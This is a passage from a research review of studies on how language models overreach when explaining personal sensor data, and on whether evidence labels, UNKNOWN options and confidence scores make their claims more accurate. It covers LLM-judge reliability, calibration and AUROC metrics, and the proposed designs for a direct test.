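The score measures much of what the bounded prompt requires. The rule against untraceable causes matches the item on unsupported causes, the rule on gaps matches the item on unacknowledged gaps, and the rules on hedging and time order also have matching items. A lower score therefore partly shows that the models followed instructions, which is useful to know because Qwen mostly did not. But it is weaker evidence than an improvement on a measure the prompt did not describe. The diagnostic items come closest to such a measure because none of the six rules mentions illness or psychological states. However, a model that follows the rule on causes will also name fewer of these states as causes.

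The open and bounded prompts were also more alike than their names suggest. The open prompt told the models to be honest about uncertainty, to separate observations from interpretations where possible, and to flag weak or missing evidence. A person who types "why was I so inactive?" gives no such reminders, so the open scores may understate how far explanations go beyond the evidence in ordinary use. The bounded prompt still asked for an explanation. The audit therefore doesn't cleanly test whether asking "why?" produces the invented causes, because no prompt asked only for a description of what changed.

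The scores come from a single model judge, which was given the name of the prompt behind each explanation. The name "evidence-bounded" might have led the judge to score an explanation more leniently or hold it to a higher standard. But the prompt names cannot account for the whole result, because the judge saw them for all three models, yet GPT-5-nano's scores fell by about 60 per cent and Qwen's by 6 to 18 per cent.

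Two authors independently scored 100 explanations to check the scheme. They agreed in 75 per cent of cases on whether an explanation had any fault. Their scores correlated strongly, at 0.817, but differed on average by 0.091, or about one and a half items. That difference is larger than the average effect of the bounded prompt, which was 0.070 in StudentLife and smaller elsewhere. Averaging over thousands of explanations removes random disagreement of this size, but not a consistent bias in the judge.

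The two authors agreed on 86.3 per cent of single items. This agreement is weaker than it seems, because most answers are "no". The judge marked about 12 per cent of items, and two people who each marked 12 per cent at random would agree on about 79 per cent (0.12² + 0.88²).

More importantly, the check compares the two authors with each other. The paper and its appendices give no figure for how well either author agreed with the judge, whose marks produced every result above. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that automated judging may introduce bias and recommend trying other judges.

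Tests of other model judges give some idea of the risk. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how often judges changed their verdicts when an answer gained a cue that should not matter. Averaged over twelve tests, the median judge from 2026 changed about 10 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce, slightly more than the older GPT-4o. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that more accurate judges were less biased, but one of the strongest it tested still changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. It also found that taking a majority vote of several models helped little, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The judges in these experiments mostly chose between two answers, whereas Claude marked one explanation at a time, so the figures do not apply directly to Claude's marks. Still, they suggest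 that a larger human check would be more useful than adding more model judges.

The three models audited were small even when the audit appeared, so it is hard to say how the strongest current ones would score. Models vary widely in how well they read such data. In *WearableQA*, by Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), 14 models answered multiple-choice questions about the records of 200 real wearers, and accuracy ranged from 19.6 to 72.9 per cent, where guessing would give 10. But the models that read the data best may not be the ones that keep closest to the evidence. In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026), physicians and medical students rated sleep advice while consulting the wearer's record. The two physicians gave GPT Health 4.10 out of 5 for basing its interpretations and reasons on the record, and 4.80 to a tiny model that the researchers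 had trained for the task. That comparison covers only 30 cases, and the researchers were testing their own system, but it suggests that training for the task can matter more than size.

### An instruction in place of a label

The bounded prompt differs from a label in that it doesn't mark individual claims, so a reader of the finished text wouldn't know it had been used. It also forbids certain sentences, whereas a label would still let the model write "stress" beside "evidence inadequate". A label alone might well therefore restrain the text less than this prompt did. But it could restrain a model such as Qwen more, because models can easily fail to follow a general rule at the top of a prompt, and having to grade each claim would at least make the model assess the claims one by one.

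Under both prompts, the models received a computed summary of missing data, which resembles an uncertainty label because it crudely indicates how adequate the evidence was. The models rarely ignored relevant gaps, perhaps because of this summary, but they still supplied causes. For example, a model can report that the mood data are missing and name stress as the cause in the next sentence. The summary clearly did not prevent overreach, but its effect is unknown because every explanation was produced with it.

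The audit also cannot show which of the six rules worked, because they were all introduced together. The rule against untraceable causes may account for nearly all of the effect, in which case a label that only expresses doubt would achieve little.

### Reports that miss what the record shows

A model can avoid every fault in the audit by writing very little. Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, measured the opposite failure, which is leaving out something important. Their data came from home monitoring of 56 people with dementia, with heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, movement and sleep. For each of 100 days, a program applied fixed limits and listed the abnormal events, such as a heart rate above 90 beats per minute, and whether an abnormal reading lasted for at least 30 minutes. The main measure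 was recall:

recall = abnormal events the summary mentions / abnormal events in the record

Models given the raw readings as text mentioned between 0 and 2.1 per cent of the abnormal readings. When a program first computed averages and extremes and flagged abnormal values, that share rose to between 18.8 and 36.7 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given charts of the readings, reached 45.7 per cent. It also mentioned all the long-lasting events, but there may have been as few as five, since every score on that measure is a multiple of 20 per cent.

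The comparison between text and charts is unfair. Gemini is much larger than the other models, which had 3 to 27 billion parameters. Its prompt also supplied exact sentences for reporting an abnormal value, and these matched what the scoring program searched for. The prompt for raw readings did not state the normal limits, yet a summary that gave a high blood pressure without calling it high counted as a miss.

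The study shows that an instruction to stay within the evidence does not ensure that a model reads the evidence correctly. All the prompts included an instruction to support every statement with the data. Yet in one summary, a model wrote that a patient's systolic blood pressure "remained within normal limits" on a day when it reached 177, against a limit of 140. A summary for another patient gave a peak of 150 between 13:00 and 13:30, but the readings peaked at 188 at 14:36 and stayed high until early evening. An evidence-adequacy label would not have helped in either case, because the blood pressure data were plentiful. A program that compared each statement with the readings would have caught both errors.

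A model judge gave Llama-3-8B the same clarity score, 4 out of 5, when it found none of the abnormal readings and when it found a third of them, so the score did not show how many it had missed. Shukla and colleagues also planned to flag invented events but do not report a rate for them, so their results cannot be compared with the overreach scores.

*TRACER* (2026) describes a system for monitoring hospital patients and compares 153 checkable claims from ten model-written hourly reports with minute-by-minute records and medication logs. The records clearly supported 84 per cent of the claims. Half of the errors concerned timing, and some reports stated that a patient had received no medication in an hour when the log showed a dose. It found no invented causes. Ten reports are very few, but the contrast with the student data fits the idea that the task matters, since the hospital models had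 to report what happened in an hour, while the student models had to explain why a day was unusual.

### Comparing inferences with people's own answers

Neither the student audit nor the hospital checks can show whether a claim about someone's feelings was true. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) could test this in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, though with private messages instead of sensor data. Eighty American adolescents, many at raised risk of suicide, donated their Instagram messages and filled in eight short questionnaires about the past month. Ten openly available models, running on secure computers, then estimated each adolescent's answers using messages from the same 30 days.

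The researchers tried four ways of selecting and organising the messages. The table gives the results for one of the best, in which a model first worked out how an experience might sound in everyday chat and a program searched for messages like that. The correlation shows how well the estimates ranked the adolescents, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for none:

| Questionnaire | Correlation with the adolescents' own answers |
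|---|---|
| Talking online about mental health | 0.38 |
| Discrimination | 0.31 |
| Bad experiences with peers | 0.27 |
| Belonging | 0.05 |
| Sleep disturbance from social media | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | −0.14 |
| Social support | −0.22 |
| Problematic internet use | −0.23 |

The first three concern things that happen in messages, such as an insult or a conversation about self-harm. The models did modestly well on these and had essentially no success with the rest. With about 80 people, the negative values are hard to tell from zero. A simpler measure would have hidden the failure. The models gave nearly everyone a middling score for comparing oneself with others, which put their estimates 83 per cent of the way to a perfect match on average.

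To see how the errors arose, Ding and colleagues analysed 204 of the models' written chains of reasoning, half from more accurate estimates and half from less accurate ones. In one, a model noted affectionate emojis and lively conversations and gave an adolescent the maximum score of 7 for belonging, when the adolescent's own score was 2. In another, a model found no statement linking anxiety to social media, took this as proof that there was no problem and estimated 0, when the adolescent's score was 3.33 out of 4. Reading stress into a step count and treating a missing mood report as a normal mood are similar errors.

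The paper's leading example is social support, where models took messages offering help as evidence that the adolescent felt supported. In one case, a model estimated 3.8 out of 4, but the adolescent's own score was 0. This example does not clearly show a gap between behaviour and experience, because most of the questionnaire's items ask how often a friend posted or messaged to help or listen, not how supported the adolescent felt. The mismatch may come from support on other platforms, faulty memory or different ideas of what counts as help. Belonging and problematic internet use illustrate the gap better, because message counts cannot establish how connected a person felt.

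The study also measured how often the models expressed doubt. Two people first coded 40 of the chains sentence by sentence, with high agreement. A model then coded the rest, and a person checked its coding. Expressions of doubt made up 5.7 per cent of the codes in the more accurate chains and 4.4 per cent in the less accurate ones. Going back to check an earlier step made up 26 and 21 per cent, respectively. Ding and colleagues observed that expressing doubt did not necessarily stop a model from basing its score on an unsupported interpretation.

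The prompts let the models give an empty answer when the evidence was insufficient, which amounts to a simple evidence-adequacy label. But the researchers ran each estimate five times, discarded empty answers as invalid and took the median of the rest. If a model declined four times out of five, the results would therefore have included its one remaining number as an ordinary estimate, without the label.

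## Experiments in which models label their evidence and claims

The bounded prompt in Zhu and colleagues' audit reduced unsupported causal claims without using labels. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a model describes the same sensor data with and without required labels. The closest evidence comes from studies of chart descriptions, text annotation, medical questions and statistical reports, only some of which include a version without labels.

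### Grading and marking chart descriptions

For *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, Eliza and Rahman chose 102 charts from four collections, the largest being 42 charts from the website Our World in Data. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each described every chart under four conditions, which gives 1,224 descriptions:

| Condition | Chart image | Accompanying material, such as data tables and captions |
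|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No, and the prompt states that it exists but has been deliberately withheld |

Each model first graded the available evidence on the data values, the size of the trend and the subject of the chart, each from 0 to 5. It then wrote a description in four sections and marked every claim DIRECT, DERIVED or SPECULATIVE. The descriptions contained 17,755 marks, or about 15 per description.

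The models marked 73.9 per cent of claims in the "Real-World Significance" section SPECULATIVE, compared with 13.8 per cent in "Contextual Insights", which covered what the chart was and who had produced it. The models therefore labelled most of their claims about significance as coming from outside the chart, but still included them.

The prompt encouraged this by asking for insights based on the model's own knowledge and for what would happen if the trend continued, which a chart of past data cannot show. The instructions required the model to label any claim it could not trace to the input as SPECULATIVE, so unsupported claims were allowed if they were labeled. For the significance section, the instructions also required the model to ground every claim in an expert's account of the data. About four fifths of the requests lacked such an account, because only the Our World in Data charts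 came with one, and only in two of the four conditions. A model could have written that it had no evidence for the section, but models usually speculated and labeled the result as speculation.

Giving the models more evidence did little to reduce speculation. When Eliza and Rahman added the accompanying material to the image, GPT's share of SPECULATIVE claims fell by 6.2 percentage points. Gemini's and Llama's shares fell by 2.4 and 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Similarly, extra data streams did not reliably reduce overreach in the audit of student data.

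The evidence grades could not have prevented the speculation either, because none of them covered it. In one description of a survey chart, Llama gave the evidence an overall grade of 4.7 out of 5. It then wrote that people's concerns seemed to reflect basic needs and economic stability, and marked the claim SPECULATIVE. The high grade was reasonable for the survey percentages, but it did not apply to the explanation of why people were concerned. A sensor product could make the same mistake by grading whether the step counts are complete and showing that grade beside a sentence about stress.

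### Grades that changed when the evidence did not

In conditions 3 and 4, the models saw the same image and nothing else. A model that graded only the evidence would have given the same grade in both. Instead, the average grade rose in condition 4, where the prompt stated that other material had been withheld:

| Model | Image only | Image only, with the statement about withheld material |
|---|---|---|
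| GPT-5.4 | 1.83 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.16 | 1.73 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.63 | 2.21 |

The grades rose even though the prompt included a statement that evidence was missing, and a likely reason is that the two prompts were laid out differently. The ordinary prompt listed every kind of accompanying material, with "not provided" beside each absent item, and the withheld-material prompt had no such list. The list of missing items may have lowered the grades in condition 3. Eliza and Rahman acknowledge that they compared two whole prompts, so they can't attribute the change to the statement alone.

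The descriptions did not become more cautious. The researchers counted hedges, refusals and requests for missing information, and found no consistent increase across the models. The share of claims marked SPECULATIVE barely changed, while the share marked DIRECT rose by 3.5 percentage points for GPT and 5.5 for Gemini. The prompt's wording can therefore shift an evidence grade by a full point on a five-point scale without a matching change in the text. There is also no clear sign that higher grades led to bolder descriptions, as they should have if the grade controlled how cautiously the models wrote.

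### Wrong numbers under the label DIRECT

A DIRECT mark is useful only if the claim is in the data. For 76 of the charts, Eliza and Rahman had a data table or similar record that a program could search. The program extracted 4,210 numbers from claims marked DIRECT and found a match for 77.5 per cent of them. The match rate was 79.7 per cent for Gemini, 79.0 for GPT and 71.3 for Llama. All these percentages combine the four conditions, including the two in which the model had only an image to read.

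The program counted a number y as correct if the record contained any value x such that

|y − x| ≤ max(0.5, 0.02|x|).

This rule is sometimes too lenient. On a chart of proportions between 0 and 1, the program would accept an answer of 0.7 where the true value was 0.3. It would also accept the right number attached to the wrong country. In other cases the rule is too strict. The prompt's definition of DIRECT included values "directly calculable" from the data, so the program could count a correct total as an error because it did not appear in the table. The definition of DERIVED also included calculations, so the models had no clear way to choose between the two marks. The 77.5 per cent is therefore a rough measure of agreement, and the true error rate could be higher or lower.

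The labels may be more reliable when the sensor record contains a few simple totals, such as 2,100 steps compared with the usual 7,800. But a program that has those totals can check the numbers directly, so the model doesn't need to label where they came from.

The larger limitation of the chart study is that it had no comparison version that asked for the same four sections without labels, so it cannot show whether labelling reduced speculation. Labelling might even have increased it, since a model that can mark a claim "SPECULATIVE" may be less likely to leave the claim out.

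### When the text does not contain the answer

A label can also replace a claim instead of accompanying it. If a form asks for the cause of an inactive day and offers "cannot determine" as an answer, a model that chooses that option names no cause.

*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested whether models answer "cannot_determine" when a text neither states nor clearly implies the requested information. The researchers wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared the names of 995 celebrities and other public figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna had to record each person's occupation, age group, country and gender using only the text, and could answer "cannot_determine" for any of the four. Some texts contradicted the facts about the famous person, while others left out all four attributes.

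The models never chose the famous person's details over contradictory details in the text. When the text didn't give an occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot_determine" for that field. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation in 17.0 per cent of cases, age group in 14.9 per cent and country in 6.8 per cent. For example, when a text stated only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden, the model recorded her occupation as entertainment. It never filled in these fields for invented names.

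Luna gave 359 answers that the texts did not support, and 354 of them were true of the famous person. Checking the answers against an encyclopaedia would therefore have missed nearly all of this epistemic overreach.

One added sentence in the prompt changed how often Luna guessed:

| Addition to the prompt | Unsupported occupations |
|---|---|
| None | 17.0% |
| Work as fast as possible | 20.0% |
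| Annotators with low accuracy will be removed | 25.7% |
| A bonus for every specific answer | 29.3% |
| The person may only share a name with someone famous | 0% |

The bonus and the threat both made guessing more attractive, as Kalai and colleagues' account of test scoring would predict. The threat is more worrying because a developer might add it hoping to make the model careful. The reminder about shared names removed the problem entirely, although the original prompt's general rule to use only the text had not. The reminder also lowered Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9 to 77.7 per cent in texts that did indicate gender. The equivalent reminder for sensor data would state that no stream measures stress or mood, but none of these experiments tested this.

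All three models sometimes inferred gender from a name when the text gave no other clue, and Luna did so most often. Inferring gender from a name is closer to explaining sensor data than recalling a celebrity's job is, because a first name is weak evidence of gender, just as a short night's sleep is weak evidence of stress. Models seem better at recognising that a text contains nothing relevant than at ignoring a suggestive clue.

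A second task showed that a model can label one answer honestly and still let unsupported information affect another. Wang and Song asked the models to rate job applicants' leadership from 1 to 10 using notes that mentioned only hobbies. Gemini never assigned an applicant a famous namesake's occupation, but it rated applicants with famous names 0.28 points higher on average, against a baseline of 1.08. Similarly, a sensor product might record the cause of a quiet day as unknown but still write an account that suggests that stress caused it.

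These results concern form fields, which are easier to leave undetermined than an explanation the user has asked for. Wang and Song offered "cannot_determine" in every version, so they did not measure the effect of offering it.

### Adding an UNKNOWN option to medical questions

In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) compared the same task with and without the option to answer UNKNOWN. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of two medical collections, MedReason and MedQA, and had models judge every answer option separately, first as TRUE or FALSE only and then with UNKNOWN also allowed. For MedReason, they also tested models that were given a written chain of medical reasoning and had to rely on it alone.

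The table shows the percentage of options in each category. For the version with UNKNOWN, the percentage of wrong answers is calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy and the share of options answered.

| Questions and model | Right, no UNKNOWN | Wrong, no UNKNOWN | Right, UNKNOWN offered | Wrong, UNKNOWN offered | UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason, GPT-5.5 | 88.9 | 11.1 | 87.8 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
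| MedReason, DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3 | 15.7 | 84.3 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| MedReason with reasoning supplied, GPT-5.5 | 95.6 | 4.4 | 92.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| MedReason with reasoning supplied, DeepSeek-R1 | 93.7 | 6.3 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| MedQA, GPT-5.5 | 95.5 | 4.5 | 95.1 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| MedQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 85.8 | 14.2 | 86.9 | 13.1 | 0.0 |

The models rarely used UNKNOWN, and it removed few errors. With no reasoning supplied, GPT-5.5 used it in place of about as many right answers as wrong ones on MedReason. With reasoning supplied, both models used it in place of five or six times as many right answers as wrong ones. Ranjan and colleagues interpret UNKNOWN as a sign of genuine uncertainty because the models reported lower confidence where they used it. They may be right, but most of the answers it replaced would have been correct.

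This comparison is somewhat biased against UNKNOWN replies. The answer key records whether an option is medically correct, not whether the supplied reasoning supports it. If the reasoning never mentioned an option, UNKNOWN could be the proper reply and still count as a lost correct answer. A sensor experiment would need to score whether the record supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true.

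*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false questions made models choose it on a large scale, even for questions they could answer correctly. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with a random word, the models chose that instead. Models took the option at different rates in the two studies, which suggests that its effect depends heavily on the task and the wording. If adding an "insufficient evidence" option led a model to name fewer unsupported causes, this would show better judgment only if the model also kept naming causes that the record does support, such as a logged illness.

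UNKNOWN was more useful to Ranjan and colleagues as a trigger for looking up information. In a second experiment, whenever GPT-5.5 marked an option UNKNOWN, a program looked it up in SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of medical terms, and the model judged all the options again. Accuracy on MedReason rose from 92.0 to 96.2 per cent. The second round correctly settled 64 of the 95 uncertain options, which accounts for 1.6 of the 4.2 points. The rest came from changed verdicts on other options, perhaps because the second prompt revealed that exactly one option was correct. Repeating the judgment without the dictionary raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, but that test used just 100 questions, which would have included about ten uncertain options. On the low-step day, a product could similarly treat "insufficient evidence" as a reason to ask the person for the missing mood report.

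### Labels assigned by another system

If a model's own labels are doubtful, a separate system can assign them. *Claim-Level Transparency Analysis of LLM-Generated Diagnostic Reports* used this approach on reports that four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote about the blood-test results of 36 patients. An automatic engine extracted 3,035 claims from the reports, searched the scientific literature and sorted the claims into three groups. It classed 2.7 per cent as unsupported and 30.2 per cent as plausible, meaning that they made biological sense but the engine could not verify the full chain of evidence.

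Almost a third of the claims fell between supported and unsupported, so a label with only two values would have hidden most of the doubt. But the engine checked claims against general scientific knowledge. "Stress can reduce physical activity" could pass that check without any evidence that stress reduced the person's own activity on the low-step day. The engine also worked on finished reports, so the experiment could not show whether its labels would have changed what the models wrote.

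Automatic labelling can fail badly. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a standard record to accompany an AI answer. The record links each claim to its evidence and requires a reason for every missing value, so that "not measured" can't be mistaken for zero. Both researchers belong to the organisation that develops the system they tested, and they report several failures.

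One method scored how well evidence supported a claim by counting shared words. It gave claims that the evidence contradicted an average score of 0.890, and claims that the evidence supported only 0.780. The step count example shows why. "You took 7,100 steps, far fewer than your usual 7,800" shares nearly every word with the correct sentence, while "you walked much less than normal" shares few. The method was also meant to rank claims that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted above contradicted ones. It did this in only 0.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance and the researchers' minimum of 65 per cent.

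A second method looked for conflicting numbers, dates and names. It caught 52 of 59 contradictions that the researchers had constructed. On real answers, the main version caught 33 of the 59 that contained invented material and wrongly flagged 46 of the 137 sound ones. At those rates, a product that displayed these labels would miss almost half of the answers with invented material and cast doubt on a third of the sound ones.

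In another failure, the system found the passage containing the answer, but the program that assembled the model's input cut it out in 118 of 221 cases. After a repair, the program kept the passage in all 221. An evidence-adequacy label based on what a system has stored could therefore be wrong about what the model received. In a sensor product, the label should describe the data in the prompt, even if the phone recorded more.

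Ozturk and Aydiner planned to test whether their system limits its answers appropriately when evidence is lacking, but they had not run that test. Their results concern the quality of the records and do not show whether keeping such records makes a model write more carefully.

### Comparisons that come close to a direct test

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, gave models the same statistical results and varied how much control a program had over the report. In the main experiment, two models wrote about differences in brain activity between people with obesity and people of normal weight. The researchers counted sentences that used a strong word, such as "causal" or "conclusive", without a hedge:

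| How the system controlled the report | Unhedged strong sentences per report |
|---|---|
| General instruction to keep to the evidence | 2.95 |
| A second pass to check and revise the draft | 2.75 |
| Model selects the content, program writes it out | 2.25 |
| Explicit instructions against overstatement | 1.95 |
| Fixed output format | 1.85 |
| Model must attribute statements to numbered blocks of evidence | 1.50 |
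| Program fixes each claim and its permitted strength before writing | 0.75 |

When the models attributed statements to blocks of evidence, in effect labeling the sources of their own claims, their reports contained about half as many strong sentences as under the general instruction, and somewhat fewer than under explicit instructions against overstatement. The models hedged risky claims no more often, so they seem to have avoided strong words rather than added doubt. The evidence was also presented in a different layout, which may explain part of the difference, and each row is based on only 20 reports.

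The same methods were tested on summaries of clinical trials. A person who did not know which method had produced each report checked whether it gave the right direction of effect. Under the general instruction, 103 of 120 reports gave the right direction, 14 reversed it and 3 were unclear. With required attribution, 102 were right, 6 reversed it and 12 were unclear. Reversals fell by eight while unclear reports rose by nine, which is the best available hint that a source label can make a model leave out a wrong claim. However, the reports covered just 30 trials, and the drop in reversals could be partly chance.

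In the strongest control, Fan and colleagues had a program, rather than the model, build a list of permitted claims from the statistics. A set of rules then lowered the permitted strength of risky claims. In one case, 10,041 connections between brain regions differed between the two groups, but only 8 still did after adjustment for body mass index. For this result, the rules required cautious language and banned phrases such as "independent obesity effect". Without the rules, the count of strong sentences rose from 0.75 to 1.40. Labels of permitted strength can therefore nearly halve the number of strong sentences, even when a program has already fixed the claims and numbers, if the model has to follow the labels.

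The measure would miss much of the overreach in sensor explanations because a hedged claim such as "Stress may have drained your energy" would count as zero. However, four reviewers who did not know the methods also counted unsupported content. They found an average of 0.53 instances per report under the strongest control and 1.65 under the general instruction.

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to first write a list of claims, each with a confidence number. A program then deletes every claim whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, and the model writes its answer from the remaining claims. Raising the threshold makes the answer more accurate but leaves out more true facts.

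In one stage of the training, learning to judge its claims apparently led the model to write more accurate ones. The model learned from pairs of examples that contained the same claims but different confidence numbers and reasoning about them, and the training favoured the version whose confidence better matched the accuracy of the claims. Although this stage did not reward true claims directly, the share of claims that were true rose from 78.1 to 82.5 per cent on one test, and from 49.2 to 64.7 per cent on a test of biographies. However, the claims were general facts that a search engine could verify, and developers of sensor products seldom have a verified cause for each unusual day to train on.

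### Omitting a claim, marking it or making it vaguer

Whether a model omits an unsupported claim seems to depend on how the label is used. In the chart study, labels had no consequence, and the models wrote speculative claims and labeled them. In the annotation study, the label replaced the claim, and two of the three models always used it for occupation, age and country. Liu and Wang had a program delete claims based on their labels, which guarantees omission but relies on the labels being correct.

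Requiring a model to cite evidence does not guarantee that it will leave out unsupported claims. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) describes reports on the contents of two phones, written under a prompt that required references to the evidence and a statement of its limits. In these reports, 163 of 595 claims were still unsupported. For one of the phones, the figure was 38 of 48. The study did not test a prompt without the requirement to cite evidence, so it can't show how many unsupported claims the requirement prevented.

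A model can also make a doubtful claim less specific instead of removing it, as *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes for long answers. On the low-step day, "stress kept you from your normal routine" could become "your day differed from your normal routine". The vaguer sentence gives no cause, but it follows from the step count and is more useful than an empty reply.

A direct test could use the 829 unusual days from the student audit. One group of explanations would have no labels, a second would have a label on each claim, and a third would begin with a grade for the evidence about causes. In a fourth, the model would have to delete any cause it labeled speculative. Judges would see the text with the labels removed, so that they could not give credit for caution that appeared only in the labels. They would also count the supported observations that each version left out.

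Until someone runs such a test, the evidence suggests that labels with no consequences mostly mark unsupported claims without removing them, though the attribution results from Fan and colleagues don't rule out a modest effect on the text itself. A developer who wants the sentence about stress removed should not rely on the label alone, but should instruct the model to delete sentences it labels unsupported or have a program delete them.

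## Whether the labels are accurate

A program that deletes every sentence labeled unsupported will delete the right ones only if the labels are accurate. Readers also need accurate labels, because "70%" beside a claim about stress helps them only if claims labeled 70% are true more often than claims labeled 40%. Researchers have measured this accuracy mostly on questions with known answers, but the cause of an unusual day in a sensor record is seldom known.

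### Calibration and discrimination

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy. Researchers sort the model's claims into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that are true:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, and N is the total number of claims. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

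Discrimination is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose two models make the same ten claims about a person's week. Seven claims describe changes in steps or sleep and are true. The other three name causes and are false. Model A labels every claim 70 per cent likely to be true, while model B labels the true claims 80 per cent and the false ones 40 per cent.

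| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the seven true claims | 70% | 80% |
| Confidence in the three false claims | 70% | 40% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.076 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, since seven of its ten claims at 70 per cent are true, but the reader cannot use its labels to pick out the false causes. Model B is worse calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.26 (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4), but deleting every claim it labels below 60 per cent would remove exactly the false ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better, and both calibration and discrimination improve the score.

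### Where a confidence number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence number is to ask the model for one. A program can also read the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or have the model answer many times and count how often the answers agree.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, stated nearly maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they were right. In commercial models, stated confidence also depends on the conversation. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while assigning them different roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. Calibration changed drastically with the role, and calibration error reached 44 per cent across the paper's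 tests. A model acting as a health coach is also playing a role, so its stated confidence may partly reflect the tone its developer chose.

An alternative to stated confidence uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token, the small pieces of text in which it writes. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a token score. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this score or stated confidence is better. One likely reason, according to Kim and Kang (2026) in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, is that the token score depends on the text placed before the answer. They took answers from five open-weight models to four sets of questions, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the preceding text when they read the token probabilities. With only the question before the answer, the token scores had an average AUROC of 0.57,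 compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. With the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the token scores averaged 0.76. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change clearly reversed which measure was better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

Calibration and discrimination can also favour different sources. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions about images:

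| Test | ECE, stated | ECE, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.060 | 0.076 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| MMStar | 0.217 | 0.284 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| ConBench | 0.084 | 0.123 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

On these three tests, the stated percentages were closer to GPT-4o's real accuracy, but the token scores were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stated percentages would therefore be the better choice for display, and the token scores for deciding which doubtful sentences to delete. But on AI2D, a test about diagrams, the token score's AUROC fell to 0.53. Token scores also suit one-letter answers better than prose, because a model may give very different probabilities to two wordings of nearly the same claim, such as "Stress drained your energy" and "you were too tense to go out."

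Agreement across repeated answers avoids some of these problems, but a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding (2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered each of a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times. At least four fifths of the answers agreed on 77 per cent of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48 per cent of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often but were right slightly more often. On a sample of 50 questions, Ding also tested how well agreement, mini's stated confidence and the probability it gave to its answer being true each predicted correctness. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness, at 0.31, but the sample was too small to establish that it was a better predictor than the other two.

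A model that explained the low-step day 50 times might name stress in most of the explanations, because stress is a common reason for a quiet day. High agreement would then reflect how familiar that explanation is rather than how well the record supports it. All these tests used small or older models. The strongest current models may do better, but they could still have this problem if they consistently repeat a familiar explanation.

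### Stated grades and internal signals

If a model computes a better estimate of its uncertainty than it writes down, developers might be able to extract that estimate. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) looked for such an estimate in 22 open-weight models, using medical claims graded from high to very low by the strength of the evidence behind them. He asked each model to state the grade, and separately used a simple classifier to try to predict it from the numbers the model computed while reading the claim.

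The typical model stated the right grade for 22 per cent of claims, where random guessing would give 25. The classifier was right for 47 per cent, but always answering "low" would have scored 48.5 per cent because almost half of the test claims had that grade. The classifier's higher score is therefore only weak evidence that the models had information they failed to express. On AUROC, which does not reward always giving the most common grade, the classifier scored 0.72. A program that only counted the words in each claim scored 0.79, so the internal signal probably reflected vocabulary more than any assessment of the evidence.

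The task was also hard, because the models saw only the claims and not the studies behind them. A model that explains sensor data has the record itself. Even so, the stated grades had almost no correlation with the real ones (−0.03), so a fluently worded grade is no sign that the model has assessed anything. Similarly, the evidence grades in the chart descriptions discussed earlier changed with the prompt even though the evidence stayed the same.

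### Probability words

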